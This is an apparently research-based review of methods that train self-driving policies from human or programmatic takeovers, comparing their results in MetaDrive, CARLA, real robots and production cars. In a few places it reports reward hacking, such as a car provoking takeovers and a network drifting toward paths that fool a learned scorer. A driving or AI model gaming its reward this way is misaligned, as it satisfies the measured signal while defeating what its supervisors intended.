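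The reward may even have helped. The MetaDrive policy trained with it crashed less than the one trained without it, both in training (30 crashes instead of 77) and per test drive (0.77 instead of 0.90). One run isn't conclusive, but it gives no evidence that human takeovers make a crash penalty unnecessary.

### HACO's two success rates

HACO has a success rate of 0.83 in its own paper and 0.139 in PVP's comparison. Part of the gap comes from the controls. Li and colleagues used a steering wheel, and the comparison used a keyboard. Peng and colleagues also tested the two methods with other devices:

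| Device | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 0.355 | 0.808 |
| Gamepad | 0 | 0.920 |
| Keyboard | 0.139 | 0.857 |

PVP handles all three, which is an advantage. But even with a wheel, HACO did less than half as well as in its own paper, despite training for 40,000 steps instead of 30,000. The later runs also used batches of 128 steps instead of 1,024, tripled the learning rate, and updated the networks after every step instead of every hundred. The supervisor may also have been a different person, with different habits.

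Huang and colleagues used a steering wheel and settings close to the original ones, and their HACO policies again reached 0.83, averaged over three runs. So HACO can work about as well as PVP, at least with a wheel and suitable settings. The large gap in the comparison shows that HACO is fragile, not that PVP's policies drive six times as well.

### HAIM-DRL and the traffic behind

HAIM-DRL keeps HACO's single buffer, its loss for *Q* (apart from a constant factor) and its takeover cost. Huang and colleagues add a cost for disturbing the vehicles behind. They compare it to a learner driver who brakes too sharply and hears the driver behind honk. The policy now maximises

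*Q* − α log π − *Q*ᵢₙₜ − *Q*(disturbance)

and the last term adds up future disturbance costs in the same way that *Q*ᵢₙₜ adds up takeover costs.

To compute the cost, a program imagines five cars following the self-driving car. They obey the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from the merging example. The program assumes that the self-driving car keeps up its present action for ten seconds, and it compares the followers' average speed over that time with their average speed now:

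cost = 1 − exp(−(predicted speed − current speed))

As printed, this formula has the wrong sign. If the followers slow down by 1 metre per second, the cost is about −1.7, so the policy is rewarded for holding them up. If they speed up by 1 metre per second, the cost is 0.63. According to the accompanying text, the cost should grow with any deviation, so the software presumably uses a different formula. The condition for applying the cost also looks reversed, because it is met when acceleration rises back above −5 m/s², which is when the car stops braking hard rather than when it starts.

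Whatever the correct formula for the disturbance cost is, engineers chose the number of followers, how they drive, the ten seconds, the exponential, the threshold and the weight. The cost does not depend on the supervisor's judgment, so the policy is penalized when the car brakes sharply for an oncoming vehicle, even if the supervisor approves. Somebody also chose the formula for HACO's takeover cost, but that cost is zero unless a person steps in. So HAIM-DRL does not use the simulator's reward, as Huang and colleagues say, but it still has a hand-designed reward term.

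#### Results in unseen traffic

One experienced driver supervised the training, which took 30,000 steps, or about 65 minutes. The driver was in control for 7,759 of those steps. The test used MetaDrive scenes that were not used in training.

| Measure | HACO | HAIM-DRL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Crashes per test drive | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Crashes in training | 30.05 | 29.84 |
| Human steps | 8,369 | 7,759 |

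These differences are well within the variation between runs. Removing the disturbance cost did not affect success either, as the rate was still 0.85. The cost was meant to make traffic smoother, and it may have done so. The disturbance rate was 0.038 for HACO and 0.035 for HAIM-DRL without the cost. For the full method, one table gives 0.0023 and another 0.023. The text describes a rate of around 0.02 late in training, so the larger figure is probably right, and the reduction compared with HACO would be about 40%. In one drive that Huang and colleagues show in detail, HACO's car came to a complete stop three times and HAIM-DRL's only once, at a roundabout.

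The "unseen" test roads are new arrangements of the same curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections used in training, with the same cones and warning triangles on them. In CARLA, Huang and colleagues trained in one town for 8,000 steps and tested in another. The success rate was 0.38, compared with 0.35 for HACO. The short training is one reason for the low rate, but the result gives little support to the idea that takeovers alone prepare a car for unforeseen traffic.

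### Cautious supervisors, cautious cars

Li and colleagues found that HACO's cars drove more timidly than those trained on a reward, going slowly and often giving way at intersections. A person who has to take over usually slows the car down, so the human data contains a lot of braking and the policy learns to brake often. Behind the parked van, such a car would probably wait for a longer gap than the supervisor would need.

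Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, try to overcome this limit. They note that a supervisor in doubt may stay behind a slow vehicle when overtaking would be better. In their method, C-HAC, the car first learns from takeovers with PVP's labels. A second policy then trains on an ordinary reward, and a program switches between the two policies based on the estimated confidence in each. This brings back the hand-designed reward, but the human-guided policy can limit the harm that reward causes.

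C-HAC measures confidence by replacing the single number *Q* with a bell curve that has a mean *Q* and a spread σ. For a human action, the label loss becomes, in its simplest form,

(1 − *Q*)² / 2σ² + log σ

A small σ penalizes any error in *Q* heavily, and a large σ increases the second term, so the loss is lowest when σ matches the network's typical error. H-DSAC, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Learning to Mastery*, uses the same labels to train an unmanned ground vehicle outside the simulator. Another successor, *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), reports more successes and fewer crashes than PVP after 10,000 steps in MetaDrive.

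### PVP on mobile robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou moved PVP from simulation to real robots, training a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot. Their version, PVP4Real, adds behavioural cloning's log loss on the human actions, so the policy also learns to copy the supervisor. This keeps the policy close to what people do while *Q* is still unreliable.

Training took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, which is about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including overheads. The robots started from scratch. In the harder task, the delivery robot had to drive down a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using only colour and depth images. The researchers compared PVP4Real with behavioural cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving:

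| Corridor test | Behavioural cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for a person who steps out | 60% | 100% |

The cloned policy often got stuck facing a wall, a situation that good demonstrations rarely contain. In the other task, the robots had to follow a person around a car park. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, even when the person made sharp turns that they had never made during training, while the cloned policy lost the person on every sharp turn.

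Each figure comes from 20 trials, and a robot that fails one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing all 20 without a failure. The researchers compared PVP4Real only with cloning on the robots, so the results show that learning from takeovers worked better than learning from recordings, but not that the proxy values were the reason. HG-DAgger might have done well too.

To compare PVP4Real with other takeover methods, they went back to MetaDrive and replaced the human supervisor with a program, which let them repeat every experiment eight times. The program was a reward-trained policy that succeeded in about 80% of drives, and it took over whenever the probability it gave the car's action fell below a threshold. PVP4Real completed more of the task than HACO and Expert Intervention Learning, and needed fewer takeover steps than PVP. But unlike a human supervisor, the program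 never gets tired or looks away, and it applies the same threshold every time.

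## Treating takeovers as penalties or as preferences

PVP gives the supervisor's action the highest possible value, which makes sense only if the action is good. A supervisor who notices late that the car has pulled out from behind the van may have to brake hard in the wrong lane. A car that copies this learns to do the same, when it should have stayed behind the van. Two other methods interpret the takeover differently: one treats the fact that it happened as a penalty, and the other treats it as a preference for one action over another.

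### A penalty for every takeover

People often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, therefore train a policy on the timing of takeovers. The name stands for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback. The reward is

*r* = −1 for the last step before a takeover, and 0 for every other step

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then maximises the return. The supervisor's steps go into the data with a reward of 0, so the policy can learn from them without having to copy them.

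Suppose the car pulls out from behind the van and the supervisor takes over one second later. The penalty falls on the tenth step, when the car may already be braking. If the supervisor would have taken over whatever the car did at that step, every action there ends up with a value of about −1. Temporal-difference learning then passes the penalty back to earlier steps, and the value of pulling out settles at about −0.91. Waiting behind the van is worth 0, so the car learns to wait. Learning this takes repeated experience, because the algorithm has to find the last moment at which a different action would have prevented the takeover.

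The penalty removes the incentive to provoke takeovers, but it resembles the flat penalty that kept HACO's car at its starting point. A parked car scores 0, the highest possible return, unless somebody takes over. Supervisors therefore have to step in when the car waits too long as well as when it is in danger. The car loses one point either way, so the penalty does not distinguish a takeover that saves a few seconds from one that prevents a head-on collision.

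### What the guarantee covers

Luo and colleagues compare their method with DAgger, which copies the supervisor's actions. They distinguish how well supervisors drive from how well they judge driving. A supervisor's judgement is represented by a reference policy, which may be better than their own driving. The supervisor usually takes over when the car's action is worse than the reference by more than δ, and usually doesn't otherwise. If a policy's gap is the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible, then

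gap of RLIF ≤ min(gap of the reference, gap of the supervisor's driving) + δε / (1 − γ)

gap of DAgger ≤ gap of the supervisor's driving + δε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is how often the trained policy acts differently from the supervisor or the reference. Suppose the best possible return is 100, the reference earns 95 and the supervisor's driving earns 88. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, RLIF is within 10 points of the best return and DAgger is within 17.

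The proof also assumes that supervisors would not interrupt their own driving. Under this assumption, their driving can be at most δ / (1 − γ) worse than the reference, which is 10 points in this example. The theorem does not cover a supervisor who judges at a level of 95 but drives at a level of 20. Such people are the main reason to use the method, but the case for learning from them rests on experiments.

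### Poor drivers with good judgement

Luo and colleagues ran those experiments on a simulated robot hand that turns a pen and two simulated robots that walk or hop, not on driving. The supervisor was a program that used one policy to act and a separate value function to decide when to step in. A score of 100 matches the performance of a good reference expert.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF |
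|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 90 | 73 | 88 |
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 29 | 64 |
| Walking | about 110 | 54 | 109 |
| Walking | about 20 | 12 | 103 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 80 | 109 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 108 |

The supervisor that scored 20 at walking could teach the robot to walk well only because it chose when to take over using a value function from a much better policy. With a value function from a mediocre policy, the robot's score fell from 103 to 67, and with one from a poor policy it fell to 34. RLIF therefore needs well-chosen takeovers, even though it doesn't need skilled corrections.

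Takeovers at random moments also worked surprisingly well for hopping, even though they carry no information about the quality of an action. The average score was 91, compared with 49 for HG-DAgger. This is probably because training began with 50 expert demonstrations, whose steps all had a reward of 0. Only the robot's own steps ever lost a point, which would pull the policy towards the demonstrations. With the pen, the average score for random takeovers was only 35.

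A person supervised the last two tasks, which used a real robot arm. Both started from five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds and about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 trials. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials after seven rounds.

### A preference carried into the next states

A takeover also shows that the supervisor prefers their own action to the policy's. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (PPL) applies this preference to states that the car has not reached yet. A policy that makes a mistake now would probably repeat it a few steps later, and without a stored preference the supervisor would have to correct it again there. Training works as follows:

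1. Once a second, a program predicts the car's path over the next ten steps if it keeps up its present action, and draws the path on the supervisor's screen.
2. If the path looks bad, the supervisor drives for the next second. Otherwise the policy does.
3. At each step of a takeover, the program stores the human action *a*ₕ and the action *a*ₚ that the policy would have taken. It also predicts the next *L* states that *a*ₚ would lead to.
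4. For the present state and each predicted state, it records that the person prefers *a*ₕ to *a*ₚ.
5. The policy trains on the human actions and the preferences.

The loss has one term for each kind of data:

−log σ(β log π(*a*ₕ | *s*̃) − β log π(*a*ₚ | *s*̃)) − log π(*a*ₕ | *s*)

The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, *s*̃ is a state from the preference data, and β is 0.1. The first term falls as the human action becomes more likely relative to the policy's, and the second term is ordinary behavioural cloning.

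The human action always comes from the present state, so the program assumes that it would still be right a little later. If the car is starting to pull out, steering back is still right 0.4 seconds later. But after two seconds the car may be beside the van, and the same steering would hit it. Increasing *L* therefore covers more of the dangerous states but also adds wrong preferences.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the shortfall compared with the human policy is at most proportional to

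√(*e* + δ(preference)) + δ(states)

where *e* is the error left after training. The term δ(preference) measures how far the stored pairs of actions differ from those that the person and the policy would actually produce in the predicted states. It grows with *L*. The term δ(states) measures how far the states in the preference data differ from those the policy visits, and a larger *L* is meant to reduce it. The formula doesn't give the best *L*, which the researchers found by experiment. In MetaDrive it was 4, or 0.4 seconds.

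#### Results against PVP

Five students with driving licences supervised one set of MetaDrive experiments. In the other set, the supervisor was a trained policy that itself completed 83% of test drives.

| Supervisor | Method | Supervisor's steps | All steps | Success rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | PVP | 4,900 | 10,000 | 0.46 | 71% |
| People | PPL | 2,900 | 10,000 | 0.76 | 90% |
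| Program | PVP | 2,500 | 10,000 | 0.56 | 76% |
| Program | PPL | 1,200 | 6,000 | 0.80 | 92% |

PVP needed 40,000 steps to reach its earlier success rate of 0.857, so PPL's advantage here is that it learns faster. The program applied the same takeover rule, based on the predicted path, to every method. The gap in the bottom two rows must therefore come from how each method used the takeovers. Without the preference term, PPL's success rate fell from 0.81 to 0.42. With preferences alone it was 0.04, so the policy also needs examples to copy.

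The predictions came from running the simulator forward, which a real car cannot do. A simple formula for the car's own motion did almost as well, with a success rate of 0.78, but the formula assumes everything else stands still. An oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in the one second the prediction covers, so the path past the van could look clear on the screen when it isn't.

### When the takeover comes late

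PPL carries a correction forwards in time, but a late takeover requires looking back at what the car did before it. If the supervisor reacts only when the car is about to hit a tree, the car learns how to avoid the tree but may not learn to stay on the road. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured this effect with a simulated humanoid robot, which allowed the delay to be controlled. When trained on equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger reached a reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays.

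Expert Intervention Learning treats a fixed number of steps before a takeover as bad. With long delays, that window has to be long too, and many of the steps in it will be harmless. Zhu and colleagues instead learn a cost for each step and ask the supervisor how late each takeover was, on a scale of four levels:

| Level | What the supervisor saw |
|---|---|
| 1 | A small mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
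| 2 | A serious mistake, such as one leading to a crash within ten steps |
| 3 | A crash or other failure unless somebody acted immediately |
| 4 | A failure that had already happened or was unavoidable |

The level measures how much error the supervisor tolerated. A stretch of driving that ended in a takeover should cost more than a stretch without one, provided the supervisor was at least as strict during the second. The program compares such stretches with the formula used for human preferences between drives, but replaces the return with the sum of the learned costs. Because it compares only the sums, training has to work out which steps explain the difference. Suppose stretch A consists of 20 steps of waiting behind the van and 10 of pulling out, followed by a takeover, while stretch B is 30 steps of waiting. Raising the cost of waiting by 0.1 per step adds 2 to A and 3 to B, which makes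 the fit worse. Raising the cost of pulling out affects only A, so training assigns higher costs from the start of the manoeuvre. It would also raise the cost of a harmless habit that always precedes bad overtaking, such as edging towards the centre line.

These comparisons were not enough on their own, so the researchers also added random noise to human actions and trained the cost to equal the size of the noise. Without this step, 99% of highway drives failed. The final policy minimises the learned cost in all states and copies the human supervisor's action where one exists.

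#### Highway, roundabout and intersection

People supervised the driving tests, which used a simple two-dimensional simulator. A failure meant colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side.

| Measure | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning | Learned cost with delay levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, distance in simulator units | 510 | 130 | 928 |
| Highway, failures | 85% | 100% | 34% |
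| Roundabout, completed | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout, failures | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection, completed | 52% | 48% | 51% |
| Intersection, failures | 45% | 44% | 40% |

The highway result is by far the best, and it also used the most data, over 2,200 takeovers. At the intersection, the completion rates are too close to show which method is better. Other cars there often crashed into each other and blocked the road, which limited what any policy could achieve.

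Part of the highway gain came from extra unsupervised drives, in which the program automatically marked each failure as level 4. Without those drives, the highway failure rate was 50% instead of 34%, which is still much better than HG-DAgger. The extra improvement relied on a failure signal from the simulator. Accurate delay levels also mattered, since the failure rate was 58% when the program used the requested level instead of the one supervisors reported afterwards.

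Zhu and colleagues did not test RLIF, which also assigns blame to earlier actions but doesn't account for how late the supervisor took over. It is therefore unclear how much the four levels add to ordinary temporal-difference learning.

### Letting the car ask

All these methods need somebody to watch the car continuously, which is tiring. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (AIM), let the car decide when to request help. The car learns a value function with PVP's labels reversed, so the human action gets −1 and the policy's action gets +1 if the two differ by more than a set amount. A high value means a supervisor would probably step in. Temporal-difference learning spreads these values to earlier states, so the car can request help before it reaches the difficult spot.

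The supervisor watches the first two drives. After that, the car requests help when the value of its action is in the top 5% of values from the states it has driven through. The supervisor then drives until the car's action is close to the supervisor's again. Older methods request help when the outputs of the car's networks differ. On a test road with cones and a roadblock, one older method kept requesting help along the straight. AIM requested help only near the obstacles after 2,000 steps and not at all after 4,000.

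In MetaDrive, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of a supervisor's time. For PVP and HG-DAgger, this included every step the supervisor watched.

| Method | Supervisor's driving steps | All steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| PVP | 400 | 2,000 | 0.62 |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |

Nobody watched about three quarters of AIM's training, but its supervisor drove almost five times as many demonstration steps as PVP's.

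Cai and colleagues ran no human trials. Their supervisor was a program, which could take over in the same tenth of a second that the car asked for help, whereas a person who has been reading a book first has to look up and understand the scene. A more serious problem is that nobody can stop the car if it makes a mistake without asking for help. Safety under AIM depends on the car's estimate of its own competence instead of a watching supervisor's attention, and that estimate is least reliable in situations unlike those where the car has received help.

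#### A learned fear signal

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, try to address unfamiliar situations directly. Several networks predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation. The system, SAGE, combines their predictions into a number that the researchers call fear:

fear = β × predicted chance of a violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty

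It asks for help when fear exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls when recent predictions have been wrong, a sign of unfamiliar surroundings. If the threshold were, for example, 0.7 on familiar roads and 0.3 on unfamiliar ones, a fear of 0.5 would lead to a request only on the unfamiliar roads.

A weakness of the uncertainty term is that it averages the error each network estimates for its own prediction and ignores how much the networks disagree. If one network predicts a clear road and another predicts a crash, both with low estimated error, the uncertainty is low.

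Hu and colleagues tested SAGE on 100 scenes it had not trained on, all based on Waymo's driving data. In versions altered to make other drivers more dangerous, SAGE collided in 13.2% of drives, compared with 43.8% for the reinforcement-learning algorithm SAC. However, SAC had no supervisor, and the table includes no other method that learns from takeovers. SAGE's supervisor was another trained policy, and SAGE also trained on a hand-designed reward. In four indoor tests with a small real vehicle, SAGE succeeded in all 80 trials and HG-DAgger in 70.

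Hu and colleagues warn that the fear signal may be wrong when sensors fail or the scene is very unusual, so that help comes late or when it isn't needed. They do not present the signal as a guarantee of safety. An oncoming car hidden behind the van is a difficult case because fear and uncertainty may not rise until the car is visible.

### A reward under another name

A sceptic might object that none of this is reward-free. RLIF plainly uses a reward, and the objection also holds for PPL, although its formula contains none. Suppose a policy maximises some reward *r*, minus β times its divergence from a starting policy π₀. For a choice that is scored on its own, the best policy is

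π(*a* | *s*) = π₀(*a* | *s*) exp(*r*(*s*, *a*) / β) / *Z*(*s*)

where *Z*(*s*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*s*, *a*) = β log [π(*a* | *s*) / π₀(*a* | *s*)] + β log *Z*(*s*)

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when two actions are compared. Direct preference optimisation, introduced for language models in 2023, uses this cancellation to train a policy on preferences without first fitting a reward. PPL's loss has the same form but leaves out π₀, which is equivalent to starting with all actions equally likely. If the trained policy waits behind the van 80% of the time and pulls out 20% of the time, the implied reward for waiting is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14 points, higher than for pulling out. In driving, this implied reward is closer to a long-run value than to a score for one step, because the supervisor is thinking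 about the next few seconds.

PVP's values imply a reward too. Rearranging the usual update gives *r* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′). With γ = 0.99, if a human action has a value of 1 and leads to a state where the best action also has a value of 1, its implied reward is 0.01. "Reward-free" therefore means only that the learner is given no reward. The implied reward is also why these methods can suffer from reward hacking, as when HACO's car provoked takeovers.

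But the objection is weaker than it seems, because any policy is optimal under a reward that gives a point for whatever the policy does. Even pure imitation contains a reward in this sense. The form of the signal also affects performance. When Cai and colleagues attached their labels to rewards instead of values, AIM's success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.61.

The more important difference is who supplies the signal, and when. An engineer sets the penalty for crossing the centre line before the car meets the van, and the same penalty applies on every road. A supervisor sees the van and the oncoming car, and can approve of crossing the line now and object to it a minute later without assigning numerical weights. But the supervisor gives no signal for scenes that never come up in training, whereas a written reward scores every scene, correctly or not.

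Engineers can also check a written reward before training. They can't run the indifference test on the reward implied by PPL's preferences, because those preferences leave *Z*(*s*) undetermined. The implied reward ranks actions in a given state but can't compare a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked.

Human corrections and written rewards can be combined, since they tend to go wrong in different places. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) show a person short recordings of the car's driving and let them correct an action afterwards, so nobody has to supervise it live. The policy trains on these corrections and on a rough written reward. The corrections only require the value of the human action to exceed the values of other actions by a margin. In their tests, PVP's fixed targets of +1 and −1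 worked less well with rewards, which they attribute to the targets limiting the values. This supports the view that PVP's trouble with MetaDrive's reward was a matter of scale.

In a highway test with fewer than 500 human corrections, the written reward was −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. Trained on that reward alone, the car never learned the fast overtaking the person wanted, because slow and fast driving scored the same. With the corrections added, it learned to overtake at high speed and crashed in 22% of drives. A policy that only copied the corrections drove slightly more slowly and crashed in 41% of drives.

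## Learning from takeovers in real cars

The supervisors in the MetaDrive and CARLA experiments only had to watch the car and correct it. Ordinary drivers in a car that steers itself are thinking about other things, and nobody has told them what counts as a good takeover, but the car can still record every takeover they make. In a November 2026 study, Ren and colleagues used 11,162 recorded takeovers to retrain a driving system that already runs in production vehicles in three Chinese cities.

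The system is a single network with about 140 million parameters. It uses input from seven cameras and a laser scanner to produce 32 possible paths for the next six seconds, and the car follows the one with the highest confidence. The system replans ten times a second, so the car drives only the beginning of each path it chooses. When a driver or a safety tester takes over, the car saves data from the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after. Most takeovers concerned navigation (35.8%), lane changes (33.5%) or avoiding obstacles (22.3%).

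### Moving the correction earlier

The simplest way to use these logs is to train the network to reproduce the recorded path, but the network would then learn any mistake the car made along with the person's correction. A six-second path that begins four seconds before a takeover contains four seconds of the car's driving and only two of the person's.

Zhu and colleagues dealt with late takeovers in simulation by asking supervisors how late they had been. Nobody can ask thousands of ordinary drivers, so Ren and colleagues generate earlier versions of each correction and let a second network judge them. Let *p*(*t*) be the car's recorded position *t* seconds from now. The points of a shifted path are

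*p*(0.1*k* + Δ) − *p*(Δ), for *k* = 1 to 60

where Δ is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. The subtraction moves the path back to where the car is now. If the driver is going to brake in three seconds, a shift of two seconds makes the same braking start in one.

A path taken from a later moment may not match the car's current speed or direction, so the researchers reject it if its initial speed differs by more than 5 metres per second or its heading by more than 30 degrees. The speed tolerance is generous for city streets, since 5 metres per second is 18 km/h.

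Shifting the driver's path earlier doesn't shift anything else in the scene. If the driver passed the van just after an oncoming car had gone by, passing two seconds sooner could mean hitting that car. In two of the four scenes that Ren and colleagues illustrate, some of the shifted paths leave the drivable area. The shifted paths are therefore only suggestions, and they compete with the system's own 32 plans and three copies of each plan, stretched or squeezed at random. Including the recorded path, there are 134 candidates in total.

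### How the scorer learns

The network that judges the candidates, called the scorer, gives each one a number *s* based on the scene. In normal driving, and after a takeover, its training treats the recorded path as a good example. The loss is

−log [exp(*s*(closest)) / Σ exp(*s*)]

where "closest" is the candidate nearest to the recorded path. The recorded path itself is not in the sum, because otherwise the scorer could simply learn to pick it.

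In the six seconds before a takeover, this loss counts only a tenth as much, and another one applies:

log(1 + exp(*s*(recorded) − *m*))

Here *m* is roughly the average score of the other candidates (the logarithm of their average exp(*s*)). If all the others score 0, the loss is 2.1 when the recorded path scores 2 and 0.13 when it scores −2. Training therefore pushes the score of the path that led to the takeover below that of the typical alternative, without specifying which alternative would have been right.

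Predictive preference learning, by contrast, would pair the human's action with the car's rejected one. Ren and colleagues consider such pairs unreliable for a six-second plan because the car never completed the plan. When they trained the scorer on pairs, the final system succeeded in 76.3% of test scenes, compared with 81.4% without them.

The six-second rule is still crude. It penalizes a path recorded from a tenth of a second before the takeover, even though almost all of that path is human driving, but it treats nearly the same path as a good example if the recording starts a tenth of a second later. It also penalizes six seconds of sound driving if the driver had no good reason to take over.

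Ren and colleagues also checked the scorer on 15,202 frames of expert driving without takeovers. Over six seconds, its top-scoring candidate was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's path, compared with 5.0 metres for a random choice and 0.33 metres for the best candidate available. It picked the best candidate only 12% of the time. This tests whether the scorer can identify ordinary good driving, which is easier to check than whether it can tell a justified takeover from an unjustified one.

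### Why most targets stay as they were

The scorer is used only to change some of the paths that the driving network trains on, and it never runs in the car. It replaces a recorded path with the best candidate if a takeover follows within six seconds and the candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. All other paths stay unchanged, since most of each log is driving that nobody objected to, and an unreliable scorer could easily make it worse.

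Within the six-second window, these rules replaced about 34% of the targets. Replacing a target whenever any candidate scored higher, at any time while the car was driving itself, raised the replacement rate to 78% and lowered the success rate by two percentage points. After replacing targets, the researchers retrained only the parts of the network that propose and select paths. The updated system needs no extra computing power while driving, and a carmaker could send it to existing cars over the air.

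### Results in 587 reconstructed scenes

For the closed-loop test, Ren and colleagues used takeover logs that were not in the training data. They rebuilt the scenes with 4D Gaussian splatting, a technique that can render camera images from wherever the simulated car goes. After they excluded runs with hardware faults, 587 scenes remained. "Meeting" scenes involve oncoming traffic, and the parked van would fall under "bypass".

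| Success rate | Cut-in | Meeting | Bypass | Junction | Left turn | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | 86.9% | 61.4% | 40.8% | 67.7% | 42.6% | 70.87% |
| Copying the recorded paths | 84.9% | 79.0% | 38.8% | 74.1% | 63.8% | 75.30% |
| Optimisation against predefined costs | 81.6% | 84.2% | 40.8% | 70.9% | 42.6% | 71.89% |
| Fine-tuning on the learned score | 88.2% | 73.7% | 36.7% | 76.7% | 70.2% | 77.34% |
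| Full method | 92.7% | 82.5% | 51.0% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 81.60% |

The full method reduced the number of failed scenes from 171 to 108. In one of them, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The deployed model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained one braked earlier, at about 3.8 m/s², and almost stopped.

Copying the recorded paths helped overall, so even imperfect takeovers contain useful information. It did not help in bypass scenes, where the car has to pass a parked vehicle with traffic coming the other way. Of 49 such scenes, the deployed system succeeded in 20, the copying system in 19, and the full method in 25, or about half.

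The predefined costs worked best in meeting scenes, where the oncoming traffic is fairly predictable. In bypass scenes and left turns they achieved nothing.

Fine-tuning on the learned score adjusts the driving network directly so that its paths score higher. Ren and colleagues suspect that the network drifts towards paths unlike those the scorer trained on, where the scores are no longer reliable. If so, this is reward hacking, with a reward learned from people. The full method gives the network less opportunity for this because the scorer only ranks a limited set of candidate paths before training begins.

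The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The full method succeeded in 25 more scenes than fine-tuning on the score, but the paper reports only one success rate per method, with no spread over repeated training runs. With shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, the success rate was 75.9%, and adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.5%. Many drivers may react that late. But using five altered copies of each plan instead of three lowered the rate by almost three points for no obvious reason, so chance may have contributed to both changes. The researchers also compared these settings on the same scenes they used to compare the methods, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is.

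The other vehicles in the test repeat their recorded movements, so an oncoming driver never slows down for a car that has pulled out. A drive succeeds if it passes a set of automatic checks. The paper names checks for valid output and for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, but none for whether the car followed its route, although navigation was the most common reason for taking over. A car that stopped behind the van and stayed there would apparently pass. The carmaker Changan also has a stake in the result, since one of the corresponding authors has a Changan e-mail address.

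### Takeovers by a program

Research on takeover data more often uses a program as the supervisor. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites the lack of public takeover logs and uses PDM-Lite, a rule-based driving program that reads the exact position of every road user from the CARLA simulator. PDM-Lite takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than a fixed threshold.

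The policy then learns to imitate the program's driving, as in DAgger, and afterwards to prefer the program's action to its own. On the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, the success rate rose from 25.4% to 40.8% after several rounds. After a single round, it was 29.8% with imitation alone, 33.2% with preferences alone and 34.9% with both.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, use the same program to supervise a vision-language-action model, which writes a short sentence about what to do before it plans a path. Their method, TakeVLA, has three triggers for a takeover:

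- The program would slow down behind another vehicle, but the policy has not reacted for half a second.
- A collision is less than a second away at the present speeds.
- The car is stuck in dense traffic because it has missed its chances to change lanes.

Like Ren and colleagues, they want the car to react before the takeover. No corrected path exists for that period, so they train the model to write a warning in the last second before the takeover, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. Since the model's path depends on the sentence it writes, an earlier warning should lead to earlier braking.

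A further stage replays two seconds of each scene and trains the model by reinforcement learning. The reward subtracts how far the model strays from the program's path, plus 30 points for a collision, so the method brings back a hand-designed reward. This reward also penalises the model for finding a better way past an obstacle than the program did.

After three rounds, TakeVLA succeeded on 73.7% of the Bench2Drive routes, up from 64.8% at the start. The takeover data seems to account for most of this gain. In the first round, the data alone raised the success rate to 68.5%, and adding all the other stages raised it only to 68.8%. The other stages did increase the average time to collision with road users ahead, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. It was 7.2 seconds at the start, 7.6 with the takeover data and 8.2 with all the stages.

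Gao and colleagues acknowledge that takeovers usually come from people, but they chose a program because it is consistent and can supervise as much driving as they need. The reason for each takeover is also known, since one of the three triggers must have fired. But the policy learns the intent of the engineers who wrote the rules and set the thresholds. For example, PDM-Lite's rules determine how long a gap the car needs to pass a parked van, much as a hand-designed reward would.

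Those rules are not always a good guide. PDM-Lite completes 83.5% of the Bench2Drive routes without a violation, but only 71% of the routes that test traffic signs. The policy it supervised for TakeVLA had already reached 78% on those routes before the first takeover.

*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) collects takeovers in an immersive driving simulator, where people take over for their own reasons but face no real danger. *DTCCL* (2025) uses takeovers on autonomous buses. After each one, a program creates good and bad examples by moving the surrounding road users, and retraining then continues without human supervision. The person seems to contribute only by showing where the bus had a problem. Planning performance was 48.6% better than with direct retraining.

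Ren and colleagues also cite *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) for the idea that takeover records are feedback from a deployed model's own driving on the road. Chen Lv is an author of both papers and of CoReVLA, so the three papers are not fully independent of one another.

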